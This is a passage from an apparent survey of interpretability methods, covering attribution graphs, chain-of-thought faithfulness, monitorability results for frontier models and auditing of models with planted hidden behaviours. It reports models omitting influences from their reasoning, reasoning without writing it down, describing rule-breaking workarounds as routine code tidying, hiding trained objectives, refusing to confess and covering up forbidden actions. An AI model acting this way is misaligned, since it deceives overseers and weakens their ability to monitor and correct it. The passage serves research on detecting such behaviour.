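Addition is also an unusually favourable case, because researchers can check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled some features when they first looked only at ordinary text. They thought one feature was for any sum ending in 5, but it was for the digits 6 and 9. They expect such mistakes to be much more common for vaguer features, such as the many kinds involved in refusing a request.

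### Where the graphs succeed and fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from this quarter, and they warn that even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open models two months later.

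The largest gap is in how the graph handles attention. It takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, when asked when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this choice to a feature marking the correct option, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Error terms can hide just as much of the computation. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Familiar names suppress Haiku's features for being unable to answer, and explaining why it invented an answer may require knowing that these features were inactive.

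Interventions support the graphs, but less strongly than the successful cases alone would imply. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the replacement model and the original model, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed a group of features together and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. Some checks can't fail, because the intervention holds activations fixed before a certain layer, which guarantees that direct effects there match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's actual output as the best evidence. By that standard,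 the Sacramento result is good evidence for a step through Texas, though not for every arrow in the graph.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A more basic objection, made by Méloux and colleagues in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), is that a circuit may pass every test without being the only one that does. Suppose network A has a third hidden unit, h3, with the same formula as h2, and answers "yes" when h2 + h3 is above 0.5. If either h2 or h3 is set to 0, the network still gives the right answer for all four inputs, so each unit alone is a perfect circuit.

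One reply is to require that disabling the circuit also destroys the behaviour. Neither h2 nor h3 passes this test alone, because the other can still produce the behaviour, but the two together pass. Large models have similar redundancy, such as the backup attention heads in language models. This stricter test narrows down which parts are involved, but not always which algorithm they carry out. In network B, the result of swapping h1 and h2 together fits "count the inputs, then check whether the count is at least 1" and "check directly whether either input is on" equally well.

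Another reply is that an explanation needn't be unique to be useful. This is reasonable if the goal is to predict the network's answers, since either h2 or h3 will do, but it is a poor answer if the goal is to switch a behaviour off, because disabling one circuit leaves the other working.

### Translations that fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction requires a mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues argue that if this mapping can be any function, any algorithm can be matched to a network, so we learn nothing about the network from a match.

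For example, a network can also compute "both on" by calculating a = x1 + 2x2 and outputting max(0, a − 2). Someone might claim that this network follows a different algorithm, which first works out whether exactly one input is on, and then outputs 1 if x1 is on and "exactly one" is false.

| x1 | x2 | a | Output | Translated as "exactly one on" | Translated as "x1 on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
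| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | No | Yes |

Each value of a has its own pair of translations, so any swap leads to another value of a. Swapping "exactly one on" from (1,0) into (1,1) changes the pair from "no, yes" to "yes, yes", which sets a to 1. The network then outputs 0, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap also works, so the claimed algorithm gets a perfect score. But the translation table computes whether exactly one input is on, and the network never does.

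The usual safeguard is to allow only linear translations, which read each variable along a direction in the activations. This rules out the example, because "exactly one on" goes from no to yes and back to no as *a* increases. But it assumes that networks store variables along directions, so a network that stores one differently would wrongly fail the test. As with powerful probes, controls can help. A flexible translation should work on inputs not used to construct it and do much worse on a network with random weights.

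These controls are becoming more important because flexible translations score well. In the competition Arad and colleagues describe, the one team that worked on matching variables made large gains, partly by using non-linear translations. MIB's hidden test inputs make it hard to succeed by memorising, but a translation can also do part of the computation itself in a way that works on new inputs. So a higher score alone doesn't show whether the team found the model's variables or constructed them.

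### Anthropic's change of aims

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing main goal of fully understanding networks by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. Over the previous year, the team had concentrated on work it expected to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year before this update in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

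Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. One is a growing concern that people will be less able to catch problems by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of its reasoning can be observed only with internal methods. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team now spends much of its time investigating such incidents.

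These reasons concern urgency and don't imply that full decomposition is impossible. But a method that gave insight for a quarter of prompts, and explained even those only partially, was far from explaining a whole model. An investigation can succeed with much less, because it only has to establish what led to one particular action.

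## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A language model's own account of its reasoning is the easiest logic-oriented explanation to get, because reading the model's text is much easier than tracing its circuits. Sun distinguishes free-text explanations, which give reasons for an answer, from chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer.

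### Before and after the answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it. The order therefore decides what can affect what:

question → reasoning → answer

question → answer → explanation

When a model writes its reasoning first, it computes the answer from text that includes that reasoning. If the question is 17 + 25 + 38 and the model has already written "17 + 25 = 42", it can use the 42 and only has to add 38. The activations for each token pass through a fixed number of layers, but every new token starts another pass that can build on the text so far. Writing out the steps therefore lets the model do longer calculations than it could in a single pass.

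An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have contributed to that answer. It may still be accurate, because the model can draw on the activations it computed while answering. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described a carrying step that researchers could not find in the network.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can help produce that answer, but the model may also settle on an answer early and then write steps that lead to it. A chain of thought can therefore be unfaithful by omitting something that affected the answer or by including steps the answer didn't depend on. Researchers test for omissions by planting hints in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions those that affected the answer. They test for unused steps by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

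### Planting a hint

The hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks it is B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint as a reason.

Only the hint differs between the two prompts, so it probably caused all but a few of the switches. Those few happen by chance because models pick tokens partly at random.

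Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always A. The biased prompts lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 reasoning tasks by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. The others gave plausible reasons unrelated to the order of the options.

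Those models had no special training in reasoning. Newer "reasoning models" learn by trial and error to write long chains of thought that lead to correct answers, which might make the text a better record of how they reached them. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For hints that involved something improper, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 20% and 29%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

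Given these rates, a reader can't conclude that a model ignored a hint just because its written reasoning doesn't mention it. The rest of the reasoning may still be accurate. For example, the model may have narrowed the question to two options through the steps it wrote down, then used the professor's opinion to choose between them.

### Cutting and changing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), changed the reasoning itself and checked whether the answer changed too. They used four tests:

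- They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once.
- They inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there.
- They reworded the beginning of the reasoning and let the model continue.
- They replaced the reasoning with a row of dots.

The first test resembles comprehensiveness, but it removes part of the model's written reasoning instead of part of the input. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence of reasoning as after ten, the other nine did not affect its answer.

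The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of easier questions, mostly school science. The dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning came from the text's content and not merely from the extra computation. Rewording did little harm, which suggests that the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text rather than its exact wording. On most tasks, larger models relied on their reasoning less.

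An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. Suppose someone alters the sum above to "17 + 25 = 52". If the model then answers 90, it used the written number. If it answers 80, it may not have depended on that step, or it may have corrected the error. If it corrected the error, the original answer could still have depended on the written 42. Backup attention heads cause the same difficulty in circuit analysis.

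### When a model has to write its reasoning

A hint such as a professor's opinion can affect a model's answer without any intermediate steps, so the model doesn't need to write about it. Tests that use such hints therefore focus on influences that are especially easy to leave out. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish reasoning that serves as rationalisation from reasoning that serves as computation. The model needs the text to reach its answer only when the reasoning serves as computation.

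In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated Anthropic's kind of test but made some of the hints so complicated that a model had to work through them to get the answer. When a model couldn't use the hint without writing out its reasoning, that reasoning nearly always showed that it had used the hint. METR found only three possible exceptions in about 21,000 attempts.

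Anthropic's study seems to show the opposite, because both models mentioned hints less often on its harder set of questions, with a rate 44% lower for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 32% lower for R1. But a simple hint is just as easy to use on a hard question as on an easy one. What matters is whether the model can use the hint, or carry out another step the reader cares about, without writing it down.

METR's result is a good reason to read chains of thought on difficult tasks. It doesn't show that they will reveal a bias, a guess or flattery that affects the answer in a single forward pass. It also becomes less reassuring as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.

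### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, reports how much the model can do without writing out its reasoning and how much its written reasoning reveals.

When OpenAI's researchers prevented Astra from reasoning before it answered, it could complete a much wider range of tasks than earlier models could under the same restriction. Some of these tasks required an immediate number as the answer, so the model couldn't have moved its reasoning into the reply. Similarly, results from the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can complete without a chain of thought, measured by how long a person would need, may have grown about tenfold.

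For the second, OpenAI measures monitorability, which is how well a reader can work out particular facts about a model's behaviour from what the model writes. The reader is another language model, in this case GPT-5.6 Sol, and the questions are of three types:

- Did a change to the task, such as an added hint, influence the answer?
- Which steps did the model take, on a problem with only a few possible solutions?
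- Does the result have a certain property, such as code that passes its tests by cheating?

Each question has a known correct answer. The score combines the reader's success on cases where the fact is present with its success on cases where it is absent:

score = share of present cases recognised × share of absent cases recognised

A reader that recognises 80% of the first and 90% of the second scores 0.72, while one that always answers "yes" scores 0. The first type of question is a stricter version of the hint test, since a monitor that flags a hint every time scores 0.

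Monitorability differs slightly from faithfulness, because a chain of thought could reveal that a model cheated but misdescribe how it found the trick. Still, a low monitorability score on questions about what influenced the answer usually means that the text left something out or gave a different reason.

When not told to hide its reasoning, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most chain-of-thought lengths. The gap was mostly because Astra wrote less. At the medium reasoning setting, its chains of thought were much shorter, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. Empty chains of thought are uninformative but not misleading. On several tasks, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length.

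The gap remained even at greater lengths on health questions with a patient's opinion added and on tests for destructive actions. The added information changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them independently of that information. Turpin and colleagues found the same failure in 2023. On coding tasks that a model could complete only by breaking the rules, Astra also tended to describe its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more openly described it as getting round a restriction.

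Astra's final answers, however, revealed more than Sol's. On the same health questions, they mentioned the patient's opinion more often, so the reply contained some of the information missing from the reasoning. This made up for only part of the loss. A monitor that could read everything still did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths. Some of the smaller differences are unreliable. OpenAI's researchers read the transcripts and traced several of Astra's apparent improvements to mistakes the monitor made on Sol's reasoning.

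In its launch announcement, OpenAI attributes the decline partly to Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps. The decline described in the announcement was measured in tests where the model was asked to evade monitoring, but the system card also reports a decline in other tests where it was not asked to do so.

Lindsey reports the same growth in unwritten problem-solving for Claude Mythos 5.2. This finding should also apply to Claude Fable 5.2, the version available to all users, because the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

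The argument from necessity still holds for these models, but for fewer tasks. A calculation that one model has to write out may take its successor only a single pass, which makes the successor's chain of thought optional. Results from 2025 about which tasks require written reasoning may therefore not apply to the models of late 2026.

### Comparing the reasoning with circuits

If the text alone can't show whether it is faithful, the obvious remedy is to compare it with the computation. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, attempted this in May with Llama 3.1 8B. Their method, CIE-Scorer, uses Anthropic's attribution graphs. Tracing a graph for every token of a long chain of thought takes too much memory, so the method is selective:

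1. In each sentence of the reasoning, find a few important tokens. These are places where the model was uncertain, and where a different token would have changed the rest of the sentence and the model's next predictions.
2. Trace a graph of the features that led to these tokens, and use a small neural network to compress it into a vector.
3. Make a second vector for the sentence by averaging the model's activations over all its tokens at one middle layer.
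4. Link each sentence to the next one and to later sentences with similar vectors. Do this once for the circuit vectors and once for the averaged ones.
5. Match up the two sets of linked sentences as closely as possible and measure the remaining difference.

The result is a score for the whole chain of thought:

score = sum over matched sentences of α × (difference in links)² + (1 − α) × (difference in vectors)²

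The number α sets the balance between the two kinds of difference. A high score is meant to indicate unfaithful reasoning, so Shen and colleagues train the method to lower the score for examples that people have labelled faithful and raise it for those labelled unfaithful.

The table shows how often different methods agreed with the labels on two of the four datasets.

| Method | Logic puzzles | Questions that invite common misconceptions |
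|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 42.0% | 43.3% |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 35.2% | 40.0% |
| Inserting mistakes | 57.5% | 51.1% |
| Language model judging the text | 52.9% | 61.1% |
| Earlier circuit method (CRV) | Ran out of memory | 68.0% |
| CIE-Scorer | 69.0% | 78.0% |

CIE-Scorer reached 77–78% on mathematics and biology, while the language model that judged the text reached 70–74%. Lanham and colleagues' tests score poorly in the table, but they are better at comparing tasks than at judging single chains of thought. The results of the test that cuts the reasoning short matched 72.4% of the labels in mathematics, where answers tend to depend on written steps.

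The circuits seem to contribute to accuracy, which fell by 9 percentage points on the logic puzzles and 11 on the misconceptions when Shen and colleagues removed the network that encodes the circuits. The two parts of the score also respond to different faults. The difference in vectors increased mainly when the reasoning justified an answer chosen in advance, and the difference in links increased mainly when steps didn't connect with the question or the answer.

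But the labels are a serious weakness. Annotators assigned them by looking for visible signs of these two faults, without access to the computation. The 78% therefore measures agreement with human readers, which Jacovi and Goldberg argued should play no part in measuring faithfulness. If a chain of thought looks sound but is unfaithful, the annotators will probably label it faithful, and the detector will learn to do the same. A detector that looks inside the model is needed mainly to catch such cases.

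The comparison is also indirect, because both vectors for a sentence come from the model's internals and neither gives the sentence's meaning. A reader can't learn from a high score, for example, that the text mentions carrying a 1 while the network did something else. A detector trained on one subject often worked on another, but when mathematics was involved, its results were usually less than half as good by one common measure, so it may have partly learned what unfaithful reasoning looks like in a particular subject. A test with planted hints would be more convincing, because the experimenter would know what changed the answer.

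### Training a model to name what its answer depended on

*Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026) takes its labels from the model's behaviour. Its method, CREDIT, concerns a short statement after the answer that names any outside information the answer relied on, such as a user's suggestion, or reads "none" if there was none. The statement is a source-oriented explanation in words. It can't have influenced the answer, because it comes afterwards, but a researcher can check it by removing the information and asking the question again.

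The test repeats each question four times without the suggestion and counts how often the model gives the suggested answer anyway:

- The suggestion was influential if the model followed it, but gave that answer at most once without it.
- It was not influential if the model gave a different answer, or gave the suggested one at least three times without it.
- If the model followed the suggestion and gave the same answer twice without it, the case doesn't count.

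A good statement credits the suggestion in the first case and doesn't in the second. The measure is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of influential suggestions credited + share of others not credited) / 2

A model that always credits suggestions, never credits them or guesses would score 0.5. Eleven leading models, prompted but not specially trained, scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1–31% of the suggestions that had influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so users could learn very little from its statements.

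CREDIT collects a model's own responses, corrects only the final statement to match the test result, and trains the model on the corrected versions. The table shows balanced accuracy for user suggestions. The last two columns cover only answers that agreed with the suggestion.

| Model | All, before | All, after | Agreeing, before | Agreeing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
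| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Answers that match the suggestion are the fairer test. Models seldom reach a wrong suggested answer by themselves, so a rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores 0.76–0.89 overall. On matching answers alone, the same rule can score only 0.5. CREDIT scores 0.74–0.82 on these answers, which shows that the models learned more than to check for a match. Qwen3-8B scored 0.50 after training on shuffled labels, so learning the format wasn't enough.

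The study also compared this with training a model to acknowledge suggestions in its chain of thought. That model's reasoning reached 0.74, but its final statements stayed at 0.50. It could write in its reasoning that a suggestion was shaping the answer, then write to the user that it had relied on nothing. So the chain of thought and final statement in one response can differ in faithfulness, as they did for Astra on the health questions.

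The training carried over only partly to other kinds of information. CREDIT's training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy also rose from 0.51 to 0.75 on hints in a question's metadata, which the training had not included. It hardly changed (0.62 to 0.63) for notes in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. Training on user suggestions alone lowered accuracy on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model learned to credit either the user or nobody.

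Even a correct statement doesn't prove that the model observed its own computation. The model may have learned which questions it can usually answer without help, and the study doesn't claim that it introspects. A correct statement may still be enough for a user who wants to know whether an answer independently confirms their own guess. But "none" means only that the answer would probably have been the same without the information, which could still have affected the steps leading to it. CREDIT also doesn't correct the reasoning. Some models draft the statement in their chain of thought, and the final version contradicted the draft in 26% of such responses after training, compared with 2% before.

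## What do the three kinds find when they are applied to the same model?

Researchers usually compare an explanation method with others of its own kind, such as one heat map with another. Fewer studies compare several kinds on the same models. In most of these, researchers first plant a fault or a rule in the models so that they know what a good explanation should reveal.

### Shortcuts that the user doesn't suspect

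Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared heat maps, concept activation vectors and influence functions. They trained image classifiers to rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. The pictures were X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and the shortcuts were a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that a classifier relied on its shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to pictures of other classes. They counted the classifier as faulty if it then chose the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time.

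Each kind of explanation could help someone who already suspected the right shortcut. Heat maps highlighted the tag, concept scores revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes, and influence functions placed more training pictures containing the shortcut near the top of their rankings. Heat maps and concept scores had trouble with the blur. Heat maps also often highlighted the tag even for classifiers that didn't rely on it.

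Finding an unsuspected shortcut was much harder. A heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, and a user who tests only medical concepts won't think of testing "tag". Adebayo and colleagues therefore measured how similar the heat maps of faulty and normal classifiers were for ordinary hand X-rays, where 1 means identical. Guided Backprop's maps scored 0.75, so the fault hardly showed. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb, but a user would normally have no fault-free classifier for comparison and no way to tell what the difference meant.

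The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 when participants saw no explanation. It fell to 3 when participants who had not been warned about shortcuts saw any of the three kinds of explanation. It fell further, to 2, only among participants who had been warned and saw concept scores. Unwarned participants who saw influential training pictures also gave normal classifiers a 3, so those pictures may have made them more doubtful of classifiers in general. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some methods may reveal unsuspected shortcuts. It proposes a measure that works for every kind of explanation.

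### Predicting decisions in 720 language models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) compared all three kinds of explanation on language models. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, each to follow its own secret rule. Given a list of ten facts, for example, a model might use only one to four of them to decide whether to buy a car. A third of the models also learned to give the true reasons for their decisions, a third learned to give false ones, and the rest learned to give none.

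An investigator, itself a language model, saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool for the same ten inputs. It then predicted the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. The table shows the percentage it got right, give or take about 2 points.

| Help for the investigator | Kind | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Gradient | Source | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
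| Relevance patching | Source | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | Representation | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Representation | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | Logic | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| The model's stated reason | Logic | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |

Relevance patching scores the input with backward rules like those of LRP. The logit lens, an older method related to the J-lens, reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. Stated reasons were the most helpful when they were true and slightly harmful when they were false. An auditor usually can't tell whether they are true, whereas the two kinds of input score helped in all three groups.

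Zhong and colleagues also found that whether the rule used a fact accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only about 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. The logit lens's scores depended much more on which fact was being scored, regardless of whether the rule used it. The model reads all ten facts, so its activations can encode all of them, and a tool that detects encoded facts will list both used and unused ones.

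The task suits input attribution because knowing which of ten labelled facts matter is a large part of the answer. The circuit-tracing result is more surprising, since circuits are supposed to show how a model reaches its decisions. Poor use of the tools is probably not the whole explanation, since an AI agent tried 78 ways to improve the investigator over about 25 hours, including other uses of sparse autoencoder features, and gained only one or two points over relevance patching.

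### The auditing game

Auditors of real models rarely have a list of ten facts to choose from, and *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a more open task. The researchers trained a language model to do whatever it believed would be rated highly by reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. They also trained it to keep this objective secret. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations designed to expose the behaviour. The team that failed had access to neither the weights nor the training data.

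People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore repeats the game with AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, often failing because it held on to an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data were both key to success, so representation-oriented and source-oriented methods each contributed. The researchers had used the same game to develop the agents, so the success rates may be too high.

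In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave agents written descriptions of the same model's activations. These agents did better than agents with other tools and could succeed without the training data. This is useful for outside auditors, who are unlikely to have a company's training data, although they would still need access to the activations.

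### AuditBench and its successors

A game with one model can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess. An AI investigator could chat with each model and use one extra tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

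With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools raised success to between 52% and 58% by using a second language model to write many varied prompts, such as the beginnings of texts for the audited model to continue. These tools didn't look inside the model. Internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models with stronger training against confession.

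Some tools helped greatly with particular behaviours. For one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 with a sparse autoencoder and to 14 with an activation oracle. But the investigator didn't always reach the right conclusion from useful evidence, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code just to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

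*Introspection Adapters* (April 2026) reported better results on AuditBench than any of these tools. Its method trains language models to report behaviours they have learned, so the explanation is again the model's own account, but the model has been trained to make it accurate.

These results depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) used seven training methods to produce models that showed the same behaviour about equally often, but the success of internal tools still varied widely. The behaviour was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how real faults arise, than when they added it afterwards. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted medical biases. The J-lens revealed more about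 racial bias in models that were more accurate at their task, but less about gender bias in models that had kept more of their general chat ability.

Some models may rarely show the behaviour that the methods are meant to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen 3 14B. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. This matters less for the success rates above, which come from versions based on Llama 3.3 70B.

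### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd answers to ordinary users' requests, rather than planting behaviour, and found the causes by editing the prompts. For example, when asked about a function in a short piece of code, Gemma 3 27B gave the range of its return values as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts, when the true range was 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred only once in 30 attempts.

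They then asked a language model to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. The model was always given the original conversation, and in some tests it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions, even though all had helped in earlier auditing games.

The tools usually revealed both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. Among edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and steering because a predictor that could intervene might simply run the experiment. Their result is therefore evidence against relying on readings of activations alone, but not against using them to choose an experiment.

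### From a heat map to the training pictures

An older case, the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, shows how several explanations can work together. It comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The title refers to a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to the questioner's facial expressions, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts. The classifier was an older type of model, not a neural network, but LRP works for both.

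Lapuschkin and colleagues first drew heat maps, which showed that for some horse pictures the classifier relied mostly on a tag in the lower left corner. A program then sorted the heat maps of all the horse pictures by similarity into four groups: a horse with its rider, hurdles and other surroundings, a tag in an upright picture, and a tag in a wide one. This showed that the classifier relied on the tag regularly, not just in one picture. It did so because about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, which nobody had noticed in a collection of almost 10,000 photographs. Finally, the researchers pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, and the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

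The grouping also exposed a fault in a neural network trained on the same photographs. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding added to make the pictures square. The researchers had already looked through heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this.

These shortcuts were visible and easy to locate, so heat maps suited them well. In 2026, reading a model's activations helped researchers find faulty training data in a case where a heat map might not have helped. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original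 language.

### Concept Influence

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, automate the step from an internal concept to training examples. If an ordinary influence function starts from a violent answer that also mentions privacy law, the highest-ranked examples may be about law. Concept Influence keeps the same formula but replaces the output f with the strength of a concept direction v in the activations a:

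f = v · a

The score therefore estimates how much the example affected the concept, such as "evil", and depends less on the wording of one answer. Kowal and colleagues tested it on data, including bad medical advice and insecure code, that can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. They ranked the examples, deleted those with the highest scores and retrained Qwen2.5-7B. Filtering with Concept Influence reduced malice more than filtering with ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-ranked examples increased malice. The model scored about 1 out of 100 for malice after training on the full set of insecure code, and about ten times as high after training on a small top-ranked part of it.

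The method takes as long as an ordinary influence function, about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, not counting the time to invert the Hessian. A shortcut called the vector filter takes 57 seconds. It scores each training example by v · a, where a is the activations the example produces. This measures whether the example contains the concept, not whether the model learned anything from it, so the filter can miss harmful examples that look harmless. On one dataset of mathematical mistakes, it sometimes failed completely.

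The vector filter nevertheless did best on a real collection of conversations. Fine-tuning on all of them raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% that the filter ranked safest also gave 67 for following instructions, with a malice score of 0.8. The differences in malice are small on a scale of 100, but the result suggests trying the filter first and using the slower method when the harm doesn't resemble the training examples.

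### Choosing an explanation

The table compares the kinds of explanation, using results from all the methods covered so far. Source-oriented explanations have two rows because scoring the input and scoring the training data need very different access.

| Kind | Question answered | Access needed | Cost | Strongest test passed | Best-known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-oriented: input | Which parts of the input did the output depend on? | Outputs alone for some methods, gradients for others | From one backward pass to tens of thousands of runs | Relevance patching improved predictions for models with planted rules, whatever reasons the models gave | Guided Backprop drew almost the same map after the weights became random |
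| Source-oriented: training data | Which examples shaped the output? | Weights and training data, and for MAGIC the whole training run | For MAGIC, three to five times the cost of training for each query | MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the outputs of retrained image models | With 50 documents for each fact, fewer than 10% of TRAK's top 50 were right |
| Representation-oriented | What do the activations encode? | Activations, and often labelled examples | Low for a probe, high for a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network to train | Swapping "spider" for "ant" and similar pairs gave the predicted answer in 54–70% of cases | Probes find information that the network doesn't use |
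| Logic-oriented | By what rules or steps did the model get from input to output? | Outputs for a surrogate, written text for a chain of thought, weights for circuits and proofs | Almost nothing to read a chain of thought, hours to prove one rule for a medium-sized network | Replacing Texas features with California ones changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from Austin to Sacramento | Haiku described carrying a 1 in a sum, but its attribution graph had no such step |

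Integrated gradients, Shapley values and basic LRP all gave networks A and B the same scores when both inputs were on. Agreement among these source-oriented methods therefore can't confirm whether a network computes "both on" or "at least one on". A logic-oriented explanation is needed to tell which one it computes.

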